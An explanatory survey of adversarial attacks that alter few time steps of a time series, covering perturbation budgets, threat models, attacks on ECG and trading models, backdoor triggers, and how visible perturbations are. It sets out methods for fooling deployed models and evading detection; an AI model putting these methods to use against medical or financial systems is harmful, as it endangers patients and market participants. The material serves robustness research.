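# Adversarial attacks that alter only a few time steps of a time series

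## What does it mean to attack a time series by changing only a few steps?

A time series is a sequence of measurements in time order, such as the voltage of a heartbeat or the hourly demand for electricity. Each moment in the sequence is a time step. A series that records several quantities has several channels, with one value per channel at every step. Many machine-learning models take time series as input. An adversarial attack is a deliberate change to the input that makes the model's output wrong. Early attacks on time-series models, from about 2018 onward, mostly changed the values at every step by a small amount. Other attacks change only a handful of steps, sometimes one short stretch, and leave the remaining values unchanged.

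### Models and attackers

A time-series classifier assigns a label to a whole series or to a window cut from it. One such classifier helps operators at CERN's Large Hadron Collider align bent crystals, which steer stray particles out of the beam and into an absorber. A crystal works only within a narrow range of angles, so the operators rotate it while two monitors record beam losses, one near the crystal and one at the absorber. The classifier is a convolutional neural network, which slides small learned filters along its input. It takes windows of the two-channel recording, up to 630 steps long, and labels each one "channeling" (the crystal is well aligned), "partial well" (a shallower, unwanted effect) or "no channeling". A false "channeling" label can end the scan at a poor angle, and a failure to detect channeling makes the operators scan again. *Adversarial Robustness of Time-Series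 Classification for Crystal Collimator Alignment* (Fink, Fernandez Adiego and colleagues, 2026) examines how small disturbances could mislead the classifier.

A forecaster takes the most recent T steps of a series, called the input window, and predicts the steps that follow, called the forecast horizon. Liu, Park and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Multivariate Time-Series Forecasting*, give the example of a model that predicts a stock's value partly from the recent values of other stocks. Because a forecast is a list of numbers, an attack can be more or less successful, and papers usually report how much the forecast error grew.

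An attack adds a perturbation δ to the original series X. The result, X + δ, is an adversarial example if it changes the model's output while δ stays within a size limit. *Adversarial Attacks on Deep Neural Networks for Time Series Classification* (Ismail Fawaz, Forestier and colleagues, 2019) gave an early formal definition of this kind. In its example, a small perturbation to a spectrograph of Robusta beans made a neural network label them Arabica, the more valuable bean.

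Definitions differ in the label they use for comparison, which can affect the attack success rate, the share of attempts that produce the wrong output the attacker sought. Ismail Fawaz and colleagues compare the model's label for the altered series with its label for the original. *Towards Imperceptible Adversarial Attacks for Time Series Classification with Local Perturbations* (Gu, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) compares it with the true label, so a series that the model already got wrong can count as a success before anyone has altered it.

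An untargeted attack tries to cause any wrong output, while a targeted attack tries to cause a particular one. Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Black-Box Adversarial Attack on Time Series Classification*, imagine a lending platform whose neural network judges loan applications from each applicant's transaction history. An applicant who manipulates recent transactions wants the label "approve", so the attack is targeted, although the distinction disappears when there are only two labels. Against a forecaster, an untargeted attacker pushes the forecast as far as possible from what it would have been, while a targeted attacker pushes it toward a chosen trajectory, such as a steady upward drift.

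Attackers also differ in what they know. In the white-box setting, the attacker can compute the model's gradients, which give the rate at which the output changes as each input value changes. In the black-box setting, the attacker can only send inputs, called queries, and read the outputs, but the amount of information in those outputs varies. Karim, Majumdar and Darabi (2019), in *Adversarial Attacks on Time Series*, gave their black-box attacker only the predicted label and no access to the training data. The method of Ding and colleagues needs more than a label because it compares a numerical score from one query to the next. The success rates of these two black-box attacks are therefore not directly comparable.

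A backdoor attack is a different threat, in which the attacker interferes with training, usually by planting doctored examples in the training data, as Dong, Sun and colleagues (2025) describe for classifiers in *TrojanTime*. The trained model then responds to a particular pattern, the trigger, which the attacker later inserts into an input. In *Beyond Immediate Activation*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) built triggers for forecasters that encode where in the forecast the false pattern should appear. A trigger may be short, and someone who saw only the altered input might mistake it for an adversarial perturbation of a few steps. But a model trained on clean data has no learned response to that trigger. In an adversarial attack at prediction time, the attacker leaves the model as its owners trained it and looks for inputs on which it already fails.

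### Measuring the change

A series with T steps and M channels is a table of T × M values. The perturbation is a table of the same shape, with δ(t, m) for the change at step t in channel m. Three measures of its size recur in the literature:

- The ℓ0 norm, ‖δ‖₀, is the number of entries of δ that differ from zero. (Strictly it is not a norm, since doubling every change leaves it the same.)
- The ℓ2 norm, ‖δ‖₂, is the square root of the sum of all the squared entries, the ordinary Euclidean distance between the two series.
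- The ℓ∞ norm, ‖δ‖∞, is the largest absolute change to any single value. An amplitude cap ε is the requirement that ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε.

A dense perturbation may change every time step, usually by a small amount. For example, the fast gradient sign method, one of the two attacks that Ismail Fawaz and colleagues carried over from images, adds or subtracts exactly ε at each step, depending on the sign of the gradient there. A scattered perturbation changes a few steps that may lie anywhere in the series. A localized perturbation changes a single unbroken run of steps.

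Suppose a single-channel series has 128 steps. One attacker moves every step by 0.1, and two others each move 12 steps by about 0.33:

| Perturbation | ‖δ‖₀ | ‖δ‖₂ | ‖δ‖∞ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense: all 128 steps, 0.1 each | 128 | 1.13 | 0.10 |
| Scattered: 12 steps anywhere, 0.33 each | 12 | 1.13 | 0.33 |
| Localized: 12 steps in a row, 0.33 each | 12 | 1.13 | 0.33 |

All three have the same ℓ2 norm. Concentrating the change in about a tenth of the steps makes the change at each altered step only about three times as large, because the ℓ2 norm is the square root of the sum of squared changes.

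The scattered and localized rows are identical, and would be for any other numbers, because none of these norms depends on the order of the steps. Limiting the norms therefore cannot force the altered steps to be consecutive. That requires a separate condition: for some starting step s, δ is zero everywhere outside steps s to s + k − 1, where k is the number of steps that the attacker may alter.

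With several channels, the number of altered values and the number of altered steps come apart. The ℓ0 norm of the table counts values. The number of altered steps, k, counts a step once if any of its channels changed:

k = Σₜ maxₘ 1[δ(t, m) ≠ 0]

where the bracket equals 1 if the change is not zero and 0 if it is. Croce and Hein (2019), in *Sparse and Imperceivable Adversarial Attacks*, use the same construction for colour images, where a pixel counts once whether the attacker changed its red value or all three of its colours. The two counts satisfy k ≤ ‖δ‖₀ ≤ kM, and with many channels that leaves a wide gap. In a 14-channel recording, 20 altered values might sit in two time steps or in 20.

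How much of a series an attacker may change depends on whether the limit counts time steps or single values. Ding and colleagues limit their attack to 100 "positions", and one of their datasets, UWave, has 315 steps and three channels, or 945 values. If a position is a time step, the attacker may change 32% of the series. If it is a single value, the attacker may change just under 11%. Their search procedure selects points in time, which suggests the first reading, but their stopping rule uses the ordinary ℓ0 norm, which suggests the second.

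### Why the count needs a cap

A limit k on the number of altered steps is too weak on its own, because any single value can still change without bound. Consider a linear classifier that multiplies each value x(t) by a weight w(t), adds up the products, and decides by whether the total c is above or below zero. An attacker can reverse the decision by changing any one step with a nonzero weight by slightly more than |c|/|w(t)| in the right direction. The smallest successful k is therefore 1 for both fragile and robust models. If each change is also capped at ε, the attacker can move the total by at most ε times the sum of the k largest absolute weights. Some decisions then survive the attack, and the smallest k that reverses the others can differ between models.

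Neural networks are not linear, and some limit the effect of extreme inputs, so one extreme value will not defeat all of them. Such an attack would also be easy to detect, since even a simple range check would reject a single temperature reading changed to a million degrees.

An image example from Croce and Hein gives a rough idea of how many more pixels an attacker must alter when the size of each change is capped. An attack with no cap changed the classification by altering 0.04% of the pixels, and those pixels stood out clearly. A capped attack on the same picture altered 2.7%, nearly 70 times as many. The changes were still visible, because a single global cap allows the same change in plain sky as in a busy region. Croce and Hein therefore let the permitted change vary with the local variation in the image.

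A cap on its own is too weak in the other direction, since it permits a small change to every value. The combined budget applies both limits:

at most k steps altered, and |δ(t, m)| ≤ ε for every t and m.

Ding and colleagues keep the amplitude cap, set at 0.3 by default, but replace the fixed k with a penalty. Their attack minimises the classifier's loss for the desired label plus λ‖δ‖₀, where λ is the penalty for each altered value. The altered values may fall anywhere in the series, so they are scattered.

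A single ε is also appropriate only if all channels share a scale. Fink and colleagues set a separate cap for each of CERN's two beam-loss monitors because the signals vary by different amounts. Each cap is the sum of an allowance for disturbances shared by both monitors and an allowance for the monitor's own noise. Their perturbations are dense, but an attack could easily combine such caps with a limit on the number of steps changed.

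### How many places there are to attack

The requirement of an unbroken run changes the size of the search enormously. With T = 128 and k = 12, the number of ways to choose which 12 steps to alter is

128! / (12! × 116!) ≈ 2.4 × 10¹⁶.

A series of 128 steps has 128 − 12 + 1 = 117 unbroken runs of 12 steps. Shorter runs don't need to be counted separately, because each fits inside one of these 117 with the changes at the extra steps set to zero.

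At a million queries a second, trying every scattered set once would take about 750 years, while trying every run would take about a tenth of a millisecond. The gap widens for longer series because the number of runs grows only linearly with T. A window of 630 steps, the longest that the CERN classifier takes, has 619 runs of 12 steps and roughly 7 × 10²⁴ scattered sets.

An attacker restricted to a run of consecutive steps can try every location and concentrate on choosing the values. An attacker who alters scattered steps can't try every combination and needs a shortcut, such as ranking steps by their gradients, narrowing the search region by region, or sampling at random. *Sparse-RS* (2020), a black-box attack on images that uses random search, describes the constraints of sparse attacks as non-convex and combinatorial, and as awkward even for attackers who have gradients. Non-convex here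 means that the average of two permitted perturbations can break the limit. For example, if the limit is 12 steps and two perturbations each alter 12, with none in common, their average alters 24.

The usual gradient-based methods take a small step in a promising direction and then return to the nearest permitted point. Croce and Hein show that this return is easy to compute for the combined budget. The attacker clips each change to the cap, then keeps the k pixels (for a series, the k steps) where keeping the change brings the result closest to the point before the return. But a good set of 12 steps need not be the 12 that look best at the start, and a method that moves gradually can settle on the wrong ones. The set of localized perturbations is not convex either, but once the attacker fixes a starting step, the permitted changes form a box in which each value can range between −ε and ε.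 Solving 117 of these problems, one for each starting step, is manageable.

A localized attack has few enough locations to try them all, but finding the values without gradients can still take many attempts. Suppose a black-box attacker considers only the two extremes, +ε and −ε, at each of the 12 steps in a run. With one channel, there are 2¹² = 4,096 combinations per run, or about 480,000 over all 117 runs. With three channels, a single run has 2³⁶ combinations, nearly 70 billion, which is too many to try in practice.

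A scattered attack can choose from 2.4 × 10¹⁶ sets of 12 steps, including every run of 12 consecutive steps. With the same k and ε, the best scattered perturbation is therefore at least as damaging as the best localized one, though an actual scattered attack may do worse if the shortcut it uses to pick steps misses the best set. A high success rate for scattered changes does not guarantee that an attacker confined to one stretch would do as well.

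### What "sparse" means in practice

Papers call an attack sparse when it limits the number of elements it alters, but they differ in which elements they count. Some count time steps. *Temporally Sparse Attack for Fooling Large Language Models in Time Series Forecasting* (2025) limits an attack on forecasters built on language models to 10% of the input. In *INTARG*, Kirman Tokgoz, Gungor and colleagues (2026) attack a forecaster as its data arrive, at fewer than 10% of the time steps, choosing moments when the model is confident and the expected error is largest. Neither method requires the chosen steps to be adjacent. An attack labelled "sparse" can also alter many time steps. *Keep the Lights On, Keep the Lengths in Check* (2025), a paper on detecting attacks in energy forecasting, tests one that alters 40% of them, roughly 100 of the 256 in its input window.

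An attack can also be limited by the number of single values it alters. *Learn from Adversarial Examples* (Xiao, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes nVITA, an attack that encodes a perturbation as n triples, each giving a time, a channel and the size of the change. Here n counts the altered values, so five of them could fall in one time step or in five. Other attacks limit the number of channels. The sparse attack of Liu and colleagues alters only a few of the series that a forecaster receives, but it may alter every step of each, so it may be dense when measured by time steps.

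Attacks described as "local" may also change more than a few time steps. Gu and colleagues' attack concentrates on a shapelet, the short stretch of a series that best separates one class from the others, but it also applies a perturbation a tenth as strong to the rest of the series. It then filters out the slow-moving part of the whole perturbation. This filtering alone would generally spread a short change over every time step. The resulting perturbation is dense, with a pronounced peak.

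Fewer attacks are restricted to consecutive time steps. *ECGadv* (2019), an early attack on classifiers of heart recordings, varied the "attack duration", the part of the recording that the perturbation affects, on the grounds that a shorter attack is less likely to be exposed. *Are Time-Series Foundation Models Deployment-Ready?* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses the combined budget, which allows scattered steps, but by default it perturbs only the last steps of the input window. The clearest argument for requiring consecutive steps comes from reinforcement learning, the study of software agents that learn by trial and error. *Understanding minimal time attacks on reinforcement learning agents* argues that attacks on scattered "critical moments" assume an attacker who can intervene at arbitrary times, which is often unrealistic. It proposes a stricter model in which the attacker gets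 only a small number of consecutive steps.

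## Who could change only a few time steps, and what would they need?

A threat model describes the attacker against whom a defender is planning. Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022), in *Real Attackers Don’t Compute Gradients*, divide it into the attacker's goal, knowledge, capabilities and strategy. They object that researchers usually consider only the attacker's relation to the model, when a deployed model is one component of a larger system. Other components collect and clean the data before the model receives them, and people may review the output before anyone acts on it. Four questions adapt this scheme to attacks on a few time steps:

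- What does the attacker want? The goal determines how reliable the attack must be, as well as which output it should produce. A trader who gets a new chance every minute can profit from an attack that often fails, but a patient with one scheduled heart test can't.
- Which steps and channels can the attacker reach? Access may last seconds or months, and may cover one sensor or all of them.
- What does the attacker know? Besides the model's gradients or outputs, this includes the series itself. Someone who edits a finished recording can see what happened after the altered steps, while someone who tampers with a live signal can't.
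- What checks must the altered data pass? There may be limits on plausible values, filters, comparisons with other sensors, or a person looking at the trace. The attacker may also have to stay within an instrument's ordinary noise, as Fink and colleagues did when one short perturbation turned "channeling" into "partial well" at CERN.

A threat model may assume that the attacker alters only a small number of steps, k, either because they cannot reach more or because they want to avoid notice. A model that withstands every possible ten-second change is safe from an attacker who has access for only ten seconds, but an attacker who chose ten seconds to avoid notice can try twenty when ten fails.

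### What each kind of access allows

An attacker with brief access to a sensor can alter one unbroken run of steps, in the channels that the sensor supplies. The perturbation is therefore localized, and the short access limits k in practice. The sensor's physics also limits the values the attacker can produce. A thermometer warms and cools gradually, so the attacker can't choose each reading independently, and if the attacker heats it, the readings may stay too high for a while after the attacker has left.

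Someone who can edit a few stored records has more freedom. The perturbation can be scattered across the series, and the editor can enter exact values. But someone allowed to edit a few records is often allowed to edit many. *ECGadv* gives the example of a cardiologist who alters stored heart recordings to deceive an insurer. This attacker could change the whole trace.

A short transmission fault gives an attacker the least control. Whoever interrupts the connection chooses when the gap starts and how long it lasts, but the receiving system decides what to put there. Suppose it repeats the last value that arrived before the gap, which starts at step s. The perturbation inside the gap is then

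δ(t, m) = x(s − 1, m) − x(t, m),

where x is the original series. The attacker has no values to choose. A gap of a given length allows only one attack for each starting point, and a gap during a flat stretch changes nothing. An attacker who can replace the missing data with invented values has far more options, even though the altered steps are the same.

### False heartbeats in a live signal

In *Application of Adversarial Examples to Physical ECG Signals*, Ono, Sugawara and colleagues (2021) tested an attack on a live electrocardiogram (ECG), the recording of the heart's electrical activity. They targeted a neural network that sorts heartbeats, one at a time, into five classes. They tried to make it report premature beats, either S beats, which start above the heart's lower chambers, or V beats, which start in them. A dishonest clinic might want such a result so it can bill for unnecessary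 treatment.

An attacker on a live signal doesn't know the exact shape of the next beat, or precisely where in it the perturbation will land. Ono and colleagues therefore computed one perturbation in advance for each target class. Their procedure looked for the δ that maximised

E[log P(target class | b + shifted δ)] − λ × (strength of δ at frequencies that the filters remove).

Here b is a recorded heartbeat of any class, and E is the average over many such beats and random time shifts. The term after the minus sign penalizes changes that would never reach the classifier, because the system's filters keep only frequencies between 0.5 and 50 cycles per second. The amplitude also had to be capped, because another program divides the trace into beats before classification, and a large disturbance could make it detect beats that don't exist.

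When the researchers added these perturbations to stored heartbeats, the S version succeeded 65.4% of the time and the V version 56.2%. The V version needed a larger amplitude, 0.4 compared with 0.1875, on a scale where heartbeat values run from 0 to 1.

Ono and colleagues then injected the perturbations into the sensor readings of a healthy volunteer. Each trial lasted two minutes. They ran ten trials with each perturbation, injecting it 40 times per trial, and ten control trials with no injections. On average, the S perturbation produced about five more S beats per trial than the control, and the V perturbation about three more V beats. These success rates of roughly 8 to 12% are far below those on stored data. They suspect that hardware noise and imperfect matching of the perturbation to the length of each beat caused the drop.

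The V result is clearer than the S result because the classifier reported no V beats in the control trials. Without any attack, it mislabelled an average of 11.6 normal beats per trial as S, and the injections raised that to 16.4. An increase of that size, from ten trials on one volunteer, is weak evidence of control over the diagnosis. The classifier also labels individual beats, and a few extra premature beats in two minutes might not change a doctor's conclusion about the patient.

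The attackers' equipment stayed connected throughout each trial, so their access would have allowed longer perturbations. They chose short ones because a longer disturbance is harder to place and more likely to coincide with a change in heart rate or a movement by the patient. *ECGadv* shortened its attacks to avoid exposure, but in its simulations they usually succeeded much less often as the affected part shrank from 30 seconds to 5.

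Even a short disturbance may alter many of the time steps the classifier receives. No single change can exceed ‖δ‖∞, so a perturbation must alter at least (‖δ‖₂/‖δ‖∞)² values. If the published norms are accurate, that minimum is about 59 values for the S perturbation and 190 for the V perturbation. Since the classifier receives only one beat at a time, these could be a large part of its input.

Ono and colleagues computed their perturbations with full knowledge of the classifier. They concluded that hospital staff were the most likely attackers, since they might have both access to the device and inside information about the model. The attack also relied on nobody looking at the trace, since a heart specialist would probably notice the disturbance.

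### Orders that stay on the book

Some trading models take their input from an order book, which lists the outstanding offers to buy and sell a share at each price. Any trader can alter that input by placing an order, without breaking into anything. *Adversarial Attacks on Machine Learning Systems for High-Frequency Trading* (Goldblum, Schwarzschild and colleagues, 2021) studied models that use the order book to predict prices. Each input covered 60 seconds, with one snapshot every hundredth of a second. Each snapshot became a single number, the average of the ten best buy prices and ten best sell prices, weighted by the number of shares at each. From these 6,000 numbers, the models predicted whether the average would rise, fall or stay about the same over the next ten seconds.

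An order can stay on the book long after the trader places it. The researchers' simulation adds it to every later snapshot that includes its price, until a trade occurs at that price. If {a} is the sequence of orders and p is the rule that carries them forward, the perturbation of the book is p({a}).

Suppose a trader places one order ten seconds into the window, the order's price stays among the ten best, and nobody trades at that price. The order affects the remaining 5,000 snapshots, so k is 5,000 even though the trader acted at only one time step. A limit on how often someone can act therefore doesn't limit how many steps of the input they can change, unless each action affects a single reading.

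Goldblum and colleagues first attacked with full knowledge of the model, using whole numbers of shares and at most $100,000 of capital. For Ford shares, they compared the optimised orders with randomly placed ones. The models were a linear classifier, a multilayer perceptron (a plain neural network) and an LSTM, a network that processes a sequence step by step:

| Model | Accuracy, no attack | With random orders | With optimised orders | Average capital for the optimised attack |
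|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 34.7% | 34.4% | 16.7% | $26,808 |
| Multilayer perceptron | 36.6% | 33.1% | 7.2% | $24,055 |
| LSTM | 36.4% | 35.5% | 21.8% | $10,340 |

Guessing would be right a third of the time, so the models were only slightly better than chance before the attack. Goldblum and colleagues describe this as normal for price prediction. The random orders had budgets of over $2 million. The optimised orders added at most 0.4% to the shares on the order book, and they cost the attacker less than a dollar on average because few of them led to a trade.

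No real trader could carry out that attack, because it chooses orders at the start of each minute using data from the end of that minute. It also requires the correct label and the details of someone else's model. Goldblum and colleagues therefore computed a single sequence of orders from past data, using a model of their own, and applied it to new data and other models. They counted a success when the orders changed a correctly classified input to the label the attacker wanted. On Ford data, a sequence computed on the multilayer perceptron succeeded 40% of the time against the LSTM and 12% of the time against the linear model. Its orders amounted to about 0.8% of the shares on the book.

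Money and visibility, rather than the number of time steps, limit this attacker. In one comparison, penalising large orders cut their size from 3.8% of the order book to 0.9%, and successful attacks fell from 157 to 123 out of 341. The penalised attack also used fewer orders, but only as a side effect of making them less conspicuous. The attack resembles spoofing, in which traders fake supply or demand with orders they often intend to cancel. The United States banned spoofing in 2010, so a trader who tried the attack would have to escape market surveillance as well as fool the model.

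Goldblum and colleagues' simulation replays historical trading, so other traders don't react to the attacker's orders. In *Taking Over the Stock Market*, Nehemya, Mathov and colleagues (2021) object that the method is limited to thinly traded shares, because a busy order book can change completely before the attacker's orders arrive. But Goldblum and colleagues found Nvidia the hardest to attack, even though it had about a fifth of Ford's trading volume. Nvidia's share price was much higher, so even one share was a coarse change. Their simulation places orders without delay, however, so this result doesn't test the objection.

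### Control of a data stream

Nehemya and colleagues gave their attacker much wider access. A dishonest broker, or someone who has broken into the connection, alters the prices that a trading program receives. The program examines 25 one-minute records and predicts whether a share will be higher or lower five minutes later. Since the attacker doesn't know future prices, they need a universal perturbation, a single v that works on data they haven't seen. The researchers searched for one such that

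f(x + v) = y for as many samples x as possible, with ‖v‖₂ ≤ ε,

where f is the model and y is the label the attacker wants, in this case "increase". Here ε limits the overall ℓ2 size, not the change to any single value.

The perturbation v was computed from 120 samples taken over three trading days in January 2018, then added to samples from the following six weeks. The average change was about 0.02% of the share price, or a few cents on a $141 share. For five large companies, the models labelled on average more than 92% of the altered samples "increase". Random changes of the same size shifted that percentage by no more than two points.

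The 92% includes samples that the model would have labelled "increase" without an attack. Half the test samples were real increases, and the models were right about two-thirds of the time. If they erred equally often on rises and falls, they would have labelled about half the samples "increase" with no attack. The effect is still large. The attack also worked on models that the attacker hadn't used, with rates of 93 to 95% for IBM and Apple shares, although all the models shared the same code for preparing the data. It was least successful in early February 2018, when the market fell sharply.

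This perturbation is dense. The limit on ‖v‖₂ lets the attacker change all 25 minutes, and someone who controls the whole stream has no reason to change only a few. We can't tell from the results what the same attacker could do with access for only two or three minutes. Nehemya and colleagues also tested separately sampled windows, whereas in live trading each minute appears in many overlapping windows. *Temporally Unified Adversarial Perturbations for Time Series Forecasting* (2026) points out that existing attacks may require different changes to the same moment in different windows, which is impossible with real data.

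The simplest check Nehemya and colleagues propose is to buy data from several brokers and compare the feeds. An attacker would then have to alter every feed consistently. The researchers doubt many traders would pay for the extra feeds, and small timing differences between brokers can cause false alarms.

In a 2026 threat model for energy forecasting, Kirman Tokgoz and colleagues consider an attacker who receives electricity readings minute by minute. The attacker has only a recent stretch of data and must decide whether to alter a reading before seeing the next one. They can compute the model's gradients, but can't change its parameters, its training data or the anomaly detector. They could attack at any time, but aim to do so only about 10% of the time, partly to get more effect from each change and partly to avoid detection.

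The attack starts when the model's prediction interval, the range predicted to contain the next value, is wider than about 90% of recent ones. A wide interval ordinarily means that the forecast is uncertain, but Kirman Tokgoz and colleagues treat it as a sign of confidence. Their rule as written therefore seems to pick the moments when the forecast is least reliable, rather than the confident ones they set out to attack.

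### Incidents on record

There is no documented case of anyone misleading a deployed time-series model by computing a change to a few time steps. The closest known incident involved a thermometer in Paris, but no machine-learning model.

According to Euronews (2026), the reading from a weather sensor near Charles de Gaulle Airport rose 4°C in twelve minutes on 6 April 2026, while other sources showed different temperatures. A user of Polymarket, a website for betting on real events, made almost €30,000 by betting on a high reading that day. NPR's *French police probe suspected weather device tampering after odd Polymarket bet* (2026) reported that another user bet $119 on a high temperature on 15 April and made $21,398 after a similar spike. No other station in the area recorded the second spike.

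Météo-France, the French weather service, inspected the station and filed a complaint about tampering with an automated data system, according to Insurance Journal's *France Probes Weather Data Tampering After Surge in Polymarket Bets* (2026). Police were still investigating in late April, and a popular theory about a hair dryer was only speculation on internet forums.

If someone did heat the sensor, they made a localized change to one channel, probably with only brief access. They needed no gradients or queries, because the bets depended on the day's highest temperature:

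output = max(x(1), x(2), …, x(T)).

A single reading determines the result if it is higher than all the others, no matter how many there are. Comparison with nearby stations exposed the anomaly, but Polymarket reportedly relied on one sensor to settle the bets. It has since switched to a sensor at another Paris airport.

Broader searches have also found little. In conference slides, Apruzzese (2023) reported searching the AI Incident Database, a public collection of harms and failures, and finding no real incident that stemmed from adversarial examples. That search is several years old, and by March 2026 the database covered 1,366 distinct incidents, according to *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026). In *Why do so?*, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues surveyed 139 practitioners and found evidence that people had circumvented AI systems in practice, but this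 doesn't require an optimised perturbation. Apruzzese and colleagues argue that real attackers mostly guess or use simple tactics.

The lack of documented cases is only modest evidence that such attacks don't happen. A victim could easily mistake one for a sensor fault or an ordinary model error, and companies have little reason to publicise the ones they find. The Paris spikes drew attention because the bets were public and other thermometers were nearby.

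For most organisations, the risk may still be too small to justify a model built to resist attacks. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (Raff, Benaroch and Farris, 2025) compares an ordinary model of accuracy A with a robust one that is less accurate by z. It assumes that a fraction p of inputs are attacks, that every attack succeeds against the ordinary model, and that all errors are equally bad. The robust model is then worth having only if z is less than A × p, ignoring the cost of training. If the ordinary model is 95% accurate and 1% of its inputs are attacks, the robust one must be more than 94.05% accurate.

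The calculation changes when a successful attack costs far more than an ordinary mistake. Raff and colleagues give the example of a loan approved in error. If the error was an ordinary mistake, the borrower may return the money or a court can force them to, but a fraudster may already have moved it beyond the court's reach.

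## How does a short, large change differ from a small change spread over a smooth signal?

Under the same amplitude cap, an attacker who may alter every time step can do at least as much damage as one who may alter only a few. The size of the advantage depends on how strongly each step influences the model. Visibility is harder to compare, because a short burst leaves most of the series untouched but may stand out where it occurs, while a small change to every step can make a smooth curve look jagged throughout.

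### The effect on a linear model

Take the linear model again, with a weight w(t) for each step. A perturbation δ shifts its total by

Σₜ w(t) δ(t).

An attacker with an amplitude cap gets the largest shift by moving every value within reach by the full ε, up where the weight is positive and down where it is negative. If the limit is on the ℓ2 norm instead, the best perturbation makes each change proportional to its weight. The table gives the largest shift for each kind of attack, first in general and then for k = 2 and the eight weights

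w = (0.1, 0.1, 0.9, 0.1, 0.2, 0.1, 0.8, 0.7).

| Attack | Largest shift | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Dense, each change at most ε | ε‖w‖₁, which is ε times the sum of all absolute weights | 3.0ε |
| ℓ2 norm at most ε | ε‖w‖₂ | 1.4ε |
| Scattered, k steps, each change at most ε | ε times the sum of the k largest absolute weights | 1.7ε |
| Localized, k steps, each change at most ε | ε times the largest sum of absolute weights over k adjacent steps | 1.5ε |

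The scattered attack alters steps 3 and 7, which have the largest weights. The localized attack can alter only adjacent steps, so it alters steps 7 and 8. It leaves out step 3, even though that step has the largest weight, because neither of its neighbours adds more than 0.1.

The ℓ2 figure isn't comparable with the others, because ε limits the whole perturbation in the ℓ2 case and each value in the others. The dense attack in the table has an ℓ2 norm of ε√8, or about 2.8ε. An ℓ2 attacker allowed that norm could shift the output by 4.0ε.

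In this example, the localized attack achieves half the dense shift with a quarter of the steps, and doubling its cap would make the two shifts equal. If the model weighted all steps equally, altering 12 of 128 steps would give only 9% of the dense shift, and the attacker would need a cap nearly 11 times as large to match it. Against a model with all its weight in one short stretch, the localized attack would achieve the full dense shift.

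The comparison also changes if the attacks have the same ℓ2 norm, r, instead of the same cap. The largest shift from any chosen set of steps is r times the square root of the sum of their squared weights. This follows from the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, which Gu and colleagues use to find the best perturbation within a single segment. For the eight weights above, the largest shift is 1.42r for the dense attack, 1.20r for the scattered one and 1.06r for the localized one. The localized attack has 75% of the dense attack's effect, compared with 50% under the same cap. If it changes 12 of 128 equally weighted steps, it has 31%, compared with 9%. A short attack therefore looks much more efficient in a paper that limits the ℓ2 norm than in one that limits each value.

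A neural network has no fixed weights of this kind, but its gradient plays the same role for small changes. This approximation gets worse as the changes grow, so it is less accurate for a large burst than for a small dense perturbation. A network may flatten extreme values, which would weaken the burst's effect, or respond mainly to the largest value in the window, which would strengthen it.

### Three changes of the same size

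Suppose three attackers each add a perturbation with an ℓ2 norm of 1.13 to a series of 128 steps. The first adds +0.1 and −0.1 at alternate steps. The second raises four consecutive steps by 0.57, and the third adds a single slow sine cycle with an amplitude of 0.14. In the table, a jump is the difference between the changes at neighbouring steps, δ(t + 1) − δ(t).

| Perturbation | Largest change | Largest jump | Sum of absolute jumps | Sum of squared jumps |
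|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alternating signs | 0.10 | 0.20 | 25.4 | 5.08 |
| Four-step block | 0.57 | 0.57 | 1.13 | 0.64 |
| Slow sine | 0.14 | 0.007 | 0.56 | 0.003 |

It makes little sense to call one of these three perturbations "less visible" without naming the statistic. The block has the largest single change and the largest single jump. By the sum of squared jumps, a common measure of roughness, the alternating pattern is eight times as rough as the block. The sine scores very low on any measure of jumps, but it alters almost every step and holds the series above its true level for half the window. Someone who knew the true level might notice that shift first.

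An observer sees the altered series, X + δ, not δ alone. Suppose X is a flat line plus random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1. The jumps between consecutive steps of X then have a standard deviation of 0.14, so each edge of the block is four standard deviations high. The alternating pattern produces no single jump that large, but it roughly triples the sum of squared jumps, from 2.5 to 7.6. If the noise were three times as strong, the block's edges would be only 1.3 standard deviations high and could easily pass for noise.

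Counting the altered steps doesn't settle the question either. Wang, Du and colleagues (2024), in *TSFool*, changed one value in a heart recording by about 38%, which produced an obvious spike in the plot. An equally large change to one pixel of a photograph was hard to see. They proposed a different measure, the camouflage coefficient:

C = (‖x* − mᵢ‖ / dᵢ) / (‖x* − mⱼ‖ / dⱼ).

Here x* is the altered series, i is its true class and j is the class the model wrongly predicts. Each m is the average series of a class, and each d is the average distance of the class's members from m. A value below 1 means the altered series is still relatively closer to its true class. Over ten datasets, their own attack averaged 0.81 and the fast gradient sign method 1.08. They also report that studies with 65 volunteers supported the coefficient. But the coefficient compares whole series, so a single tall spike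 may hardly affect either distance if the members of a class vary widely. A low coefficient therefore doesn't rule out an obvious spike.

The same change can also be obvious in one part of a series and hidden in another. *Towards undetectable adversarial attack on time series classification* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2025) examines a dense attack on a series with both busy and flat stretches. Where the original values ranged from 0 to 1, the altered curve roughly kept its shape. In a flat stretch, it fluctuated between −0.1 and 0.1, which was easy to see.

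Kim and colleagues designed an attack that scales the permitted change to the local variation, much as Croce and Hein did for images, and confines it to selected intervals. They tested it against detectors that measure how irregular a series is. Over 55 datasets, average detection accuracy was 78 to 88% for ordinary dense attacks and 61 to 64% for the new one, where guessing would give 50%. Because the attack both scales the change and confines it to intervals, we can't tell from these averages how much of the drop in detection accuracy came from leaving most steps unchanged.

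### Why a short burst contains many frequencies

Any series of T steps is a sum of waves, each of which completes a whole number of cycles over the window. The discrete Fourier transform calculates the strength of each wave. For a perturbation δ and a frequency of f cycles per window, it is

F(f) = Σₜ δ(t) e^(−2πift/T),

and |F(f)|² is proportional to the energy at that frequency. In a window of 128 steps, the fastest possible wave has 64 cycles and changes sign at every step. The alternating perturbation has all its energy there, while the slow sine has all its energy at one cycle. The energy of the four-step block is spread over nearly all frequencies. For a block of height h and length k,

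|F(f)| = h |sin(πfk/T) / sin(πf/T)|.

The magnitude of the block's spectrum is largest at f = 0 and first reaches zero at f = T/k, which is 32 cycles for the four-step block. A shorter block has a broader spectrum. The first zero is at about 11 cycles for a 12-step block, while a change to a single step has the same strength at every frequency.

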